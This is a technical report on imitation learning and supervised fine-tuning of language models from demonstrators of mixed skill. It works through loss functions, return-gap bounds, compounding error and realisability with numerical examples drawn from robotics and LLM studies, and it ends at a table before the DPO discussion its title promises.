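# Supervised fine-tuning on mixed-quality demonstrations, and how DPO and quality-weighted training try to close the gap to the expert

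## Demonstrations, policies and the gap to be explained

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples, called demonstrations, of someone doing it. A demonstration may be a recording of a person steering a robot arm through a grasp, or a person's written answer to a question. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* as fitting a function from each situation to the action the expert took there. Developers of language models call the same technique supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They take a model already trained to predict a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with written answers.

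Supervised fine-tuning assumes that the demonstrators are worth imitating. Large datasets usually come from many people of unequal skill, and a model trained to imitate all of them tends to do worse than the best of them. The size of this gap and the chance of closing it without new data depend on who supplied the demonstrations and what else the dataset records about them.

### Policies, rewards and returns

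A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into movements. A language model is also a policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt and the text written so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

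An episode is one attempt at a task, and the horizon, H, is the number of decisions in it. A robot that chooses a movement 20 times a second and has 25 seconds to finish has a horizon of 500. For a language model, the horizon is the number of tokens in the answer, or 1 if the whole answer counts as a single action.

Reward is a number that measures how good an action or outcome is. The return of a policy, written V, is the average total reward it receives per episode. If a robot receives 1 for completing its task and 0 otherwise, the return is its success rate. For mathematics questions scored the same way, the return is the share of questions the model gets right.

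Behaviour cloning does not use reward during training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the learner receives only situations and actions, and has to come close to the demonstrator's return on a reward function it never observes. Learning is also offline, meaning that the dataset is fixed and the learner gets no new samples or feedback during training. For example, the robot cannot test a grasp, and the language model cannot have its drafts graded.

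Offline data can include a model's own output. Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether fresh data keep arriving from whether the current model produced the data. If a model wrote answers last week and human judges compared them, the stored comparisons are an offline dataset for anyone who trains on them today.

### The loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises

Suppose a dataset holds N prompts, each with one demonstrated answer. SFT looks for the policy π with the smallest value of

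L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the N demonstrations. With natural logarithms, a demonstrated answer that the model would give half the time adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it would give once in a hundred times adds 4.6 (before the division by N). Training lowers the total by making the demonstrated answers more probable, at the expense of other answers to the same prompts. Each demonstration has the same weight, 1/N, and the formula contains no term for whether an answer is any good. In robotics the same objective goes by the name of behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss.

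A second way of writing this objective makes its target plainer. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over answers it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. The order matters because p supplies the weights. If p sometimes produces an answer to which q gives no probability, the divergence is infinite, but it may be small if q sometimes produces an answer that p never does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy that minimises the SFT loss on unlimited data also minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrators' policy to the model's. The loss and the divergence differ only by the randomness in the demonstrators' answers, which training cannot change. Zeng and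 colleagues write the result for demonstrations that all come from an expert. If people of all abilities contributed, their combined policy replaces the expert's in the formula, which is why SFT reproduces the mixture.

### Why demonstrations differ in quality

Skilled demonstrators are scarce and expensive. *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives robotics and healthcare as examples of fields where collecting more expert data is often impractical and cheaper data from weaker policies look like a natural supplement.

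Robotics experiments give an unusually clean measurement of how useful weaker demonstrations are. The robomimic datasets, which accompany the study *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), include tasks for which six people of differing experience each recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control. The datasets label two operators "Better", two "Okay" and two "Worse". In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained behaviour-cloning policies on a simulated task called Square, in which the arm places a square nut on a rod. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the Better operators succeeded within 25 seconds in 55% of attempts, compared with 35% for policies trained on 100 from the Worse operators.

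Much of that difference comes from slowness. A Worse demonstration of the task lasts 1.93 times as long as a Better one on average, and the policies trained on Worse demonstrations are also slow. When Guo and colleagues extended the time limit to 100 seconds, the success rates became 57% and 52%. The quality of a demonstration therefore depends on the reward. Worse demonstrations are nearly as good as the others for training a robot that only has to finish the task, but poor for training one that has to be quick. On a second task, however, moving a can from one bin to another, the longer limit removed much less of the difference.

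Policies trained on 50 Better and 50 Worse demonstrations of Square succeeded in 47% of attempts within 100 seconds, slightly less often than policies trained on Worse demonstrations alone. Worse demonstrations take longer to record, and more of them are needed to reach the same success rate within 25 seconds. Guo and colleagues calculate that replacing Better operators with inexperienced Worse ones therefore saves money only if the Worse operators earn less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay.

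Equipment can also spoil a competent operator's demonstrations. If the video feed lags behind the robot, the operator notices an overshoot late, pauses, and corrects it, and the recording still ends in a successful grasp. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained policies on successful demonstrations that contained detours and found that the policies kept about 90% of the extra path length. Filtering the dataset for success would not have removed these detours.

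Flawed demonstrations for language models usually come from people who are rushed or don't know the subject. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) paid online workers to answer 1,000 instructions and told them to spend one to two minutes on each. One instruction asked for an explanation of "random forest", a statistical method that combines many decision trees. A worker replied that it was a forest, usually in nature, that did not appear on maps. The time limit was meant to produce errors, so the study is weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary datasets. But Ye and colleagues also cite ChatGPT training data that was rated "flawless" and later found to contain flaws.

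### What a dataset records about quality

A dataset may contain only demonstrations, so each prompt comes with an answer but no score, and the random-forest reply looks like any other. It may also include scores, such as a human rater's mark or the result of an automatic test. A label for the demonstrator, like robomimic's "Better" and "Worse", works as a coarse score shared by all of that person's demonstrations.

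The remaining possibility is a set of preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student asking how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on such pairs.

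Some datasets include demonstrations, ratings and comparisons. For OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection of 161,443 messages, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies, rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness, and ranked competing replies to the same prompt. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports 461,292 ratings. A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons. A developer could run plain SFT on the replies, weight them by their ratings, or train on the comparisons, and each method would use different information from the same volunteers.

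### The expert, the data and the optimum

In this report, the expert policy is the policy of the good demonstrators. It may differ from the optimal policy, which has the highest return of all policies and which perhaps no demonstrator in the dataset follows. The theory does not require the expert to be optimal, and Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy.

The data policy describes the combined behavior of all the demonstrators, good and poor. Li and colleagues model each demonstration in the pooled data as coming from the expert with probability η and from some other policy with probability 1 − η. When a demonstration consists of a single decision, the data policy is a weighted average of the two policies. In longer episodes, the weights vary by situation, because demonstrators who act differently reach different situations. The weights also depend on how the data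 is sampled for training. In the half-and-half Square datasets of Guo and colleagues, the longer Worse demonstrations supplied 66% of the training sequences under default sampling.

A return gap is the return of some comparison policy minus the return of the learned policy, and it means little until one names the comparison. Measured from the optimum, it splits into two parts:

V(optimal) − V(learned) = ( V(optimal) − V(expert) ) + ( V(expert) − V(learned) ).

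The first part is what the good demonstrators themselves fail to achieve. The second, which Li and colleagues call the imitation gap, is how much worse the learner does than those demonstrators. Perfect imitation of the expert eliminates the second part but leaves the first unchanged, and imitation can't be relied on to do better than that. Reliably reducing the first part requires information about reward, such as scores or preferences, because demonstrations alone don't show where the expert could have done better.

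A model trained on demonstrations is sometimes more accurate than the demonstrator. Ye and colleagues found this when they trained large language models on answers from smaller, error-prone ones. The large models had already learned a good deal in pretraining and did not copy every mistake. They were still much less accurate than the same large models trained on correct answers, and the SFT loss does not guarantee any improvement over the demonstrator.

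### A running example

A small numerical example makes it possible to compare methods by hand. One question has three possible answers: a good one with reward 1, a mediocre one with reward 0.5 and a bad one with reward 0. Each answer counts as a single action, so H = 1. Experts supply 40% of the demonstrations and always give the good answer. The other demonstrators supply 60% and give the good, mediocre and bad answers with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

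| | Reward | Experts (40% of data) | Others (60% of data) | Data policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Bad answer | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| Return | | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 |

In a sample of 100 demonstrations with exactly these proportions, the experts contribute 40 good answers, and the others contribute 10 good, 20 mediocre and 30 bad ones. With 50 good answers in total, the return of the data policy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6, which is 0.4 below the expert's return of 1. This gap is also the others' share of the data, 0.6, multiplied by the 2/3 difference between their return and the expert's. Ten of the 50 good answers come from non-experts, so keeping only the experts' answers would give a different dataset from keeping only the good answers.

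The KL divergence from the expert policy to the data policy is log 2, or about 0.69, because the data policy gives the expert's only answer half the time. The reverse divergence is infinite because the expert never gives the mediocre or bad answers that make up the other half of the pool.

No answer has a reward above 1, so the expert is optimal here and the whole return gap is an imitation gap. If there were a fourth answer with reward 1.5 that no demonstrator gave, the optimal return would be 1.5, and a perfect imitator of the expert would still fall 0.5 short of it.

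Without scores or preferences, the training data contains only the 100 answers, and the good one can be distinguished only because it is the most common. With scores, each answer is labeled 1, 0.5 or 0. A preference pair might record that a judge chose the good answer over the bad one, but that single record would be the same if the good answer were worth only 0.6 instead of 1.

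## How close imitation comes when every demonstration is the expert's

Without the non-experts, the running example has 40 demonstrations, all of which give the good answer. Plain SFT then learns to give that answer every time and earns the expert's return of 1. Most tasks are harder, because the learner meets prompts and situations that no demonstration covers, and an expert may not always act the same way. How much return the learner loses relative to the expert depends on the number of demonstrations, the horizon and the range of policies the model can represent.

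### From distance to return

A trajectory is the complete record of an episode, with every situation and action in order. When a whole answer counts as one action, the trajectory is just the prompt and the answer. Each policy produces each trajectory with some probability, and the total variation distance measures how far two such distributions p and q are apart:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(τ) − q(τ)|,

where τ runs over all trajectories. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no trajectory in common. Return is an average over trajectories. Moving a share of the probability from some trajectories to others therefore costs at most that share times R, the largest total reward an episode can bring (if rewards are never negative):

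V(expert) − V(learned) ≤ R × TV.

The bound can be loose when the learner is slightly imperfect. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a form of behaviour cloning that adds one to the count of every possible action, so that none has probability zero. After 40 good answers, this rule gives the good answer probability 41/43 and the other two 1/43 each. The total variation distance from the expert is 2/43, or 0.047, but the return gap is only 0.035, because half of the misplaced probability goes to the mediocre answer, which still earns 0.5. The bound would be exact if both other answers earned nothing.

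Theory for the logarithmic loss mostly uses another measure, the squared Hellinger distance:

D²(p, q) = Σ ( √p(τ) − √q(τ) )².

Squared Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 2, and its square root, D, is never smaller than the total variation distance. The return gap is therefore at most R × D. In the smoothed example, D² is 0.047 and D is 0.22. KL divergence would also work, but it can be infinite, so the KL guarantee in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* requires every policy under consideration to give every action some minimum probability. A bound that uses Hellinger distance doesn't need this condition.

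### Errors that compound

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations the expert reached, but the policy has to act in the situations it reaches itself. A robot that drifts off the expert's path receives camera images unlike any in the dataset, so its next action is more likely to be wrong. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

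Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and each of the H steps earns between 0 and 1. If the learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, the return gap is at most εH², and never more than H. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues derive this informally in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers loses the reward of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. These expected losses sum to about εH²/2 when εH is small.

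A robot that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step of a 500-step task has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake. If each correct step earns 1 point and the first mistake ends the run, the robot loses an average of 107 of the 500 possible points. If it could recover after each mistake, it would lose an average of half a point.

One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed such a method, called DAgger, and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Its loss grows only linearly with the horizon if the expert can recover from a wrong action with little added loss. But DAgger needs an expert to be available during training, so it is not an offline method.

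Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the learner's error rate ε as given and does not relate it to the number of demonstrations. Their example of quadratic loss also assumes a learner that errs at that rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves the same example perfectly after a single demonstration.

### Counting demonstrations in a tabular problem

To account for dataset size, Rajaraman and colleagues studied tabular problems, where a policy is a table with a separate entry for each of |S| situations at each step. A demonstration in one situation therefore gives no information about any other. When the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning copies the expert's action wherever a demonstration shows it and acts arbitrarily elsewhere.

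A situation that arises with probability p at some step is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N. Its contribution to the error is at most p(1 − p)^N, which never exceeds 1/N. Over all situations, the error rate is then at most |S|/N. Substituting this for ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound gives a return gap of order

|S|H² / N.

Doubling the horizon quadruples this bound, although it also doubles the largest possible return.

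No algorithm can improve on this order in every tabular problem. Rajaraman and colleagues construct tasks on which any learner falls short of the expert by order |S|H²/N, even if it can query the expert throughout N episodes, as DAgger does. In states the data don't cover, a learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads.

Knowing where actions lead helps a learner get closer to the expert. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, give an efficient algorithm that uses this knowledge to reduce the gap to order |S|H^(3/2)/N. The difference can be larger in practice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, describe simulated locomotion tasks with a horizon of 1,000, on which methods that practise in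 the environment nearly match the expert after one demonstration, while behaviour cloning does not.

For a language model, the result of each action is known, because the action adds a token to the text. But every text that could come up is a separate situation, and there are so many that a bound proportional to their number is useless.

### The bound for the logarithmic loss

A useful bound for language models has to allow for generalisation from one prompt to another. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) obtain one by counting policies instead of situations. Let Π be the policy class, the set of policies that training can choose from, and suppose that it is finite. If the demonstrations are independent samples from the expert, Π contains the expert policy and training finds the lowest loss in Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

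D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions of the expert and the learned policy. The requirement that Π contain the expert policy is realisability.

The horizon does not appear in the formula. A trajectory's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so minimising the loss token by token is the same as fitting the distribution of whole trajectories, and the proof does not have to add up separate errors from each step. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that other standard losses, such as squared error, depend more heavily on the horizon even when Π contains the expert.

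For a deterministic expert, the return gap shrinks as fast as D² itself. A trajectory on which the learner departs from the expert's choices has probability zero under the expert. If the learner gives it probability q, it adds (√q − 0)² = q to D². The learner's total probability of departing is therefore at most D², and as long as it does not depart it earns what the expert earns. Hence

V(expert) − V(learned) ≤ R × D² ≤ 2R log(|Π|/δ) / N.

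An expert that acts at random can be harder to match. Suppose that the expert flips a fair coin between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0, and that the learner gives the better one with probability 0.45. The return gap is 0.05, while D² is only 0.0025. The gap is now about as large as D, so the general guarantee has a square root:

V(expert) − V(learned) ≤ R × D ≤ R √( 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N ).

The table gives both bounds for a class of one million policies, a failure probability δ of 0.05 and a largest reward of 1.

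| Demonstrations | Bound on the gap, deterministic expert | Bound on the gap, stochastic expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.0034 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 0.00034 | 0.018 |

To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 takes about 3,400 demonstrations from a deterministic expert and about 336,000 from a stochastic one.

Imitation can reach the fast rate even when the expert is random. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove this for single-step problems whenever the expert is optimal, even if it varies among equally good answers. An optimal expert never gives an inferior answer, so all the probability the learner puts on inferior answers counts towards D². For other experts, their bound moves gradually from 1/N towards 1/√N as the expert falls further short of the optimum.

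For tabular problems, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound for stochastic experts that is larger than the deterministic one only by a factor of log N. This bound is an average over the datasets the expert might have produced. A learner that estimates the coin's probability at 0.55 does better than the expert, and on average this cancels the loss from an estimate of 0.45. The slower rate is a guarantee for the one dataset a developer has.

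These bounds can still depend on the horizon H through R and log|Π|. If each step earns up to 1, then R equals H. If the policy also has separate parameters for every step, log|Π| grows with H. A table that picks one of |A| actions in each situation at each step can take |A|^(|S|H) forms, so the deterministic bound becomes of order |S|H² log|A| / N. This matches the tabular result apart from the factor log|A|. A language model applies the same parameters at every token and often receives a single reward at the end, in which case neither R nor log|Π| grows with H.

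One million policies is a tiny class for neural networks. A model with a billion 32-bit parameters has about 2 to the power of 32 billion possible settings, which makes log|Π| about 22 billion. The deterministic bound would fall below 1 only after 44 billion demonstrations. The formula also leaves out pretraining, which gives a model a far better start than an arbitrary member of the class. The bound is more useful for working out what the gap depends on than for predicting its size in a real model.

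### When the model cannot represent the expert

Realisability fails when a small model imitates a much larger one, or when a robot's policy lacks information that guided the demonstrator, and compounding error can then return. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which some policy in Π is within a squared Hellinger distance ε² of the expert, but minimising the logarithmic loss selects one at a squared distance of order ε²H. With ε² = 0.0001 and H = 500, the best policy in Π has D = 0.01, while the one SFT selects may have D around 0.2.

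Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any other loss that sums a separate term for each token incurs a factor of order H in the worst case. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, avoids this factor but requires a nested optimisation that is impractical for large models.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much realisability matters for language models. They improved a base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, and used the improved model as the expert. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the expert's answers. The student can represent the expert because both models have the same architecture.

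The experiments covered three mathematical training sets with base models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In Countdown, the task is to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from given numbers, such as 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1. GSM8K contains word problems, and DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 harder problems. On all three, SFT matched the expert's accuracy. An online method, in which the student wrote answers and the expert scored them, was no more accurate than SFT and no faster to train.

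SFT on other sources fell well short of them. Zhang and colleagues used ground-truth solutions for Countdown and, for GSM8K, answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The student trained on DeepSeek's answers also lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the student trained on the sibling model's answers lost less than half a point. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than those in training, the student trained on ground-truth solutions again did much worse.

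These results are good evidence that a very accurate source can be a poor one to imitate, but weaker evidence that this is because the student cannot represent the source's answers. Zhang and colleagues infer this but do not measure it. A sibling model trained by reinforcement learning probably stays close to the base model in style and reasoning, so its answers may be easier to learn. A student that could represent DeepSeek's answers in principle, but could not learn them in a few thousand training steps, might produce the same results.

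### A failure that needs only one step

Distance to the expert does not explain such failures well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its output, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Answer lengths alone put the total variation distance between the two models at 0.30 or more, yet their accuracies differed by only 5.5 percentage points. A student can write very differently from its expert and still solve nearly as many problems, but it can't be expected to learn a good policy if the demonstrations rarely show one it can follow.

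Zhang and colleagues prove this with a horizon of one, so errors can't compound over later steps. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. The expert gives A 99% of the time and B the rest of the time. A and B each earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. The student can't produce A, so it has to choose between B and C. It would do perfectly by always answering B, but only one demonstration in a hundred shows that B is the right choice.

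After 100 correct demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that all of them show the first answer. The student then has to guess, so its expected return gap is about 0.18. A language model might be in a similar position if a strong expert usually goes straight to the solution and seldom writes out the longer working that a small model needs.

The general result uses a coverage coefficient, C, which is the largest ratio between the probability that the best student policy gives an answer and the probability that the expert gives it. In the example C is 100. For any offline method there are problems on which the expected gap is at least of order

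C log|Π| / N,

up to a maximum of order 1. If the student can represent an optimal expert, C can be 1, and the dependence on N and |Π| is the same as in the fast rate above. Otherwise C can be arbitrarily large.

### What online imitation requires

Online imitation avoids this shortage because the student can try an answer and look up the probability that the expert gives it. In the three-answer example, the expert gives the correct option probability 0.01 and the wrong one 0, so one query is enough to distinguish them. The usual version for language models, on-policy distillation, minimises the KL divergence from the student to the expert, while SFT minimises it in the opposite direction.

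The expert's probabilities also reflect preferences that have nothing to do with reward, such as a liking for short answers. Zhang and colleagues write the expert's score for an answer, typically the logarithm of its probability, as

score(x, y) = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x).

Here r is the reward, α measures how strongly the score follows it, h collects the expert's other preferences, and b depends only on the prompt. The condition is that any student policy whose average score is no more than ε below a good reference policy's has an average h at most δ above the reference policy's. Any student policy within ε of the highest achievable score then has a return at most (ε + δ)/α below the reference policy's. The condition fails if a student can get a high score by satisfying the expert's other preferences while neglecting the reward.

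A geometric example shows the difference. An action is a point on a plane and earns a reward of 1 if it lies on or above the horizontal axis. The expert's actions scatter around a point two units left of the origin and two units above it. A student whose actions must centre on the vertical axis can still match the expert's height, and online imitation gives it a return of 0.977. Another student's actions must centre on a point whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are equal. The closest such point to the expert's centre is the origin, where the student's return is 0.5.

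In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, on-policy distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised accuracy on AIME problems from 25.0% to 32.8%. Another 7B expert raised it only to 27.1%. Zhang and colleagues estimated (ε + δ)/α for both experts and found it smaller for Skywork, as the theory predicts. But the estimate used the measured accuracy of 162 saved versions of the student, so a developer without access to rewards could not use it to choose an expert. A developer with only stored demonstrations also cannot look up the expert's probabilities for new answers.

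### Questions with several correct answers

A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation. Realisability is then a strong assumption, because Π must contain a policy that chooses among them exactly as the demonstrator does. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true reward function belongs to a known, limited class, and they allow the demonstrator to choose among answers in any way.

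When the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Any small policy class can be turned into an equally small reward class by giving each policy a reward function that marks as correct exactly the answers the policy might give. The reverse doesn't work, because even one reward function with two correct answers to a question permits infinitely many optimal policies, one for every way of dividing the probability between those answers.

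Under the weaker assumption, minimising the logarithmic loss can fail even when every demonstration is correct. For example, a question might have 20 possible answers and two candidate marking schemes. The true scheme accepts 11 answers and the false one accepts 10. Only one answer is accepted by both, and the demonstrator always gives it. The learner must choose between two policies, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that one scheme accepts. The false scheme's policy gives the demonstrated answer probability 1/10, while the true scheme's policy gives it 1/11. Minimising the loss therefore selects the false scheme's policy. Only one of that policy's 10 answers is correct, so the learner's return is 0.1 however many demonstrations it has.

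Ordinary SFT would easily handle this question, because it could put all its probability on the demonstrated answer. Joshi and colleagues show that this kind of freedom causes a different problem on questions absent from the data. If the learner may use any policy that is optimal under some candidate reward function, every such policy that reproduces the observed answers fits the data equally well, but some get nearly all new questions wrong.

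They give another algorithm, which makes one pass through the demonstrations and comes within order log|𝓡|/N of an optimal demonstrator's return, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. This bound does not depend on the number of possible answers. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the bound shrinks more slowly as N grows.

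## What supervised fine-tuning learns from a mixture of demonstrators

When experts supply only some of the demonstrations, SFT approaches the data policy instead of the expert's policy. In the running example, the data policy earns 0.6, and more demonstrations from the same people will never raise SFT to the expert's return of 1. The shortfall has an exact formula that depends only on the experts' share of the data and how much better they are than the others.

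### Why the loss is lowest at the data policy

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the data policy gives answer y to prompt x. With unlimited demonstrations, the SFT loss on that prompt is the average of −log π(y | x) over answers drawn from p. It splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y | x) log π(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / π(y | x) ).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data policy, a measure of how much the demonstrators' answers vary. It does not contain π, so training cannot change it. The second sum is KL(p ‖ π), which is zero when π and p agree and positive otherwise. If the model can represent the data policy, the loss is therefore minimized only when π equals p.

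In the running example, the loss ranks policies in the opposite order to their returns:

| Probability of good, mediocre, bad answer | Entropy of the data | KL divergence | SFT loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 (data policy) | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 0.925 |
| 1, 0, 0 (expert) | 1.03 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

A model that already gave the good answer 90% of the time would get worse with training, because lowering the loss means moving that share towards 50%.

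A tabular policy trained on a finite dataset takes each action in each situation as often as the demonstrators in the dataset did. In the running example, its return is the average reward of the collected answers. For 100 answers drawn at random from the same demonstrators, that average has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.04. For 10,000 answers, the standard deviation falls to 0.004, so more data makes the return more predictable but does not raise it on average.

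### The return of the data policy

Longer episodes raise a complication. A learner that draws each action from the mixture might start a drive like an expert and finish it like a novice, and the combination could conceivably be worse than the average of the two. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, a 2020 paper on how to stop others from copying a policy, gives the formula for what behaviour cloning recovers from unlabelled demonstrators:

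π(a | s) = Σ p(i | s) πᵢ(a | s).

Here πᵢ is the policy of demonstrator i, and p(i | s) is the probability that demonstrator i was acting, given situation s.

Suppose a drive has two decisions, each worth 1 point if correct: which road to take and how to park. The main road is the correct choice. Experts make 40% of the recorded drives, always take the main road and always park well. The others take the main road half the time and always park badly. The main road then appears in 70% of drives, and experts make 4/7 of those. The learned policy takes the main road with probability 0.7 and then parks well with probability 4/7, so it scores 0.7 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1.1 points on average. The demonstrators also average 1.1, since the experts score 2 and the others average 0.5.

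The agreement is not a coincidence. Li and colleagues prove it with state-action frequencies. Let d(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in situation s at step h and takes action a there. The return is the sum of d(s, a) times the reward for that action, over all steps, situations and actions. If experts supply a share η of the demonstrations, the frequencies in the data are

d_data(s, a) = η d_expert(s, a) + (1 − η) d_others(s, a).

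The data policy takes action a in situation s with probability d_data(s, a) / d_data(s), where d_data(s) is the total over actions. At the first step it meets the same situations as the demonstrators, so its actions have the frequencies in the data. The same actions in the same situations lead to the same distribution of situations at the second step, and the argument repeats up to step H. The data policy therefore reproduces d_data exactly. Since the return is a weighted sum of these frequencies,

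V(data policy) = η V(expert) + (1 − η) V(others),

and the gap to the expert is

V(expert) − V(data policy) = (1 − η)(V(expert) − V(others)).

In the running example this gives the same gap of 0.4 as before. The formula has no separate factor for the horizon, so switching between demonstrators mid-episode adds nothing to the gap beyond the difference in their returns.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a more general result. Under mild conditions, any policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same state-action frequencies and the same return, even if the original policy depends on the past or on which demonstrator was chosen at the start of the episode. The two policies can still produce different trajectories. Suppose a cook always stirs a pot nine times and then stops. A memoryless policy that stops with probability 1/10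 at each decision also stirs nine times on average, but in one attempt out of ten it does not stir at all.

### The gap with a finite dataset

Li and colleagues extend the formula to N demonstrations of a tabular problem with a deterministic expert. The expected gap is then at most of order

(1 − η)(V(expert) − V(others)) + |S|H² log N / N.

The first term is the data policy's own shortfall, and the second is the error in estimating that policy from N demonstrations. The second term comes from the tabular bound of Rajaraman and colleagues for a stochastic expert, with the data policy in the expert's place. The factor log N appears because a mixture of demonstrators is stochastic even when the expert is deterministic.

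For example, suppose a problem has 100 situations and 10 steps, and each step is worth up to 1 point. Experts earn 10 points, the other demonstrators earn 5, and experts supply 40% of the data. The first term is then 3 for any N. If the constant that the bound leaves out is 1, the second term falls from 9.2 to 0.14 as N grows from 10,000 to a million.

The first term shrinks only if the share of expert demonstrations grows or the other demonstrators do better work. Adding lower-quality demonstrations can therefore lower the return of SFT. If a developer keeps the 40 expert answers in the running example but increases the others' answers from 60 to 360, η falls to 0.1 and the return falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

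Li and colleagues also construct a problem in which SFT on the pooled data must lose this much, up to a constant factor. Each episode starts in a random situation and stays there for all H steps. The expert always takes an action worth 1, and the others take one worth 0. In situations that appear in the data, the learner takes the good action with probability η on average, so it earns ηH while the expert earns H. In situations missing from the data, the learner guesses, which can work better than copying the mixture if experts are rare. Once N exceeds about 0.7|S|, lucky guesses can close at most half of the gap.

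This lower bound applies to SFT, which treats all demonstrations alike. When the expert's demonstrations are identified, a learner can ignore the rest or weight them differently, as in a method that Li and colleagues propose.

The formula for the data policy also requires all demonstrators to start from the same distribution of situations. If the other demonstrators act only in situations the expert never meets, their actions cannot displace the expert's. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, proves a bound of order |S|H²/(ηN) for this case, the same as for the expert's demonstrations alone. The harmful samples are wrong actions in situations the expert does visit. A language model comes close to the harmless case if careless people and experts answer different prompts, but a neural network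 shares its parameters across prompts, so the carelessness may still spread to the prompts that experts answered.

### When pooling still helps

Leaving out the weaker demonstrators has a drawback if there are too few expert demonstrations to cover the task. Suppose the running example has 1,000 questions instead of one, all with the same rewards, and each demonstration answers one chosen at random. On a question with no demonstration, the model guesses and gets an average reward of 0.5. The table shows the expected gap to the expert when experts supply a tenth of the demonstrations.

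| Expert demonstrations | Others' demonstrations | Experts only | Pooled, others earn 1/3 | Pooled, others earn 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 45,000 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

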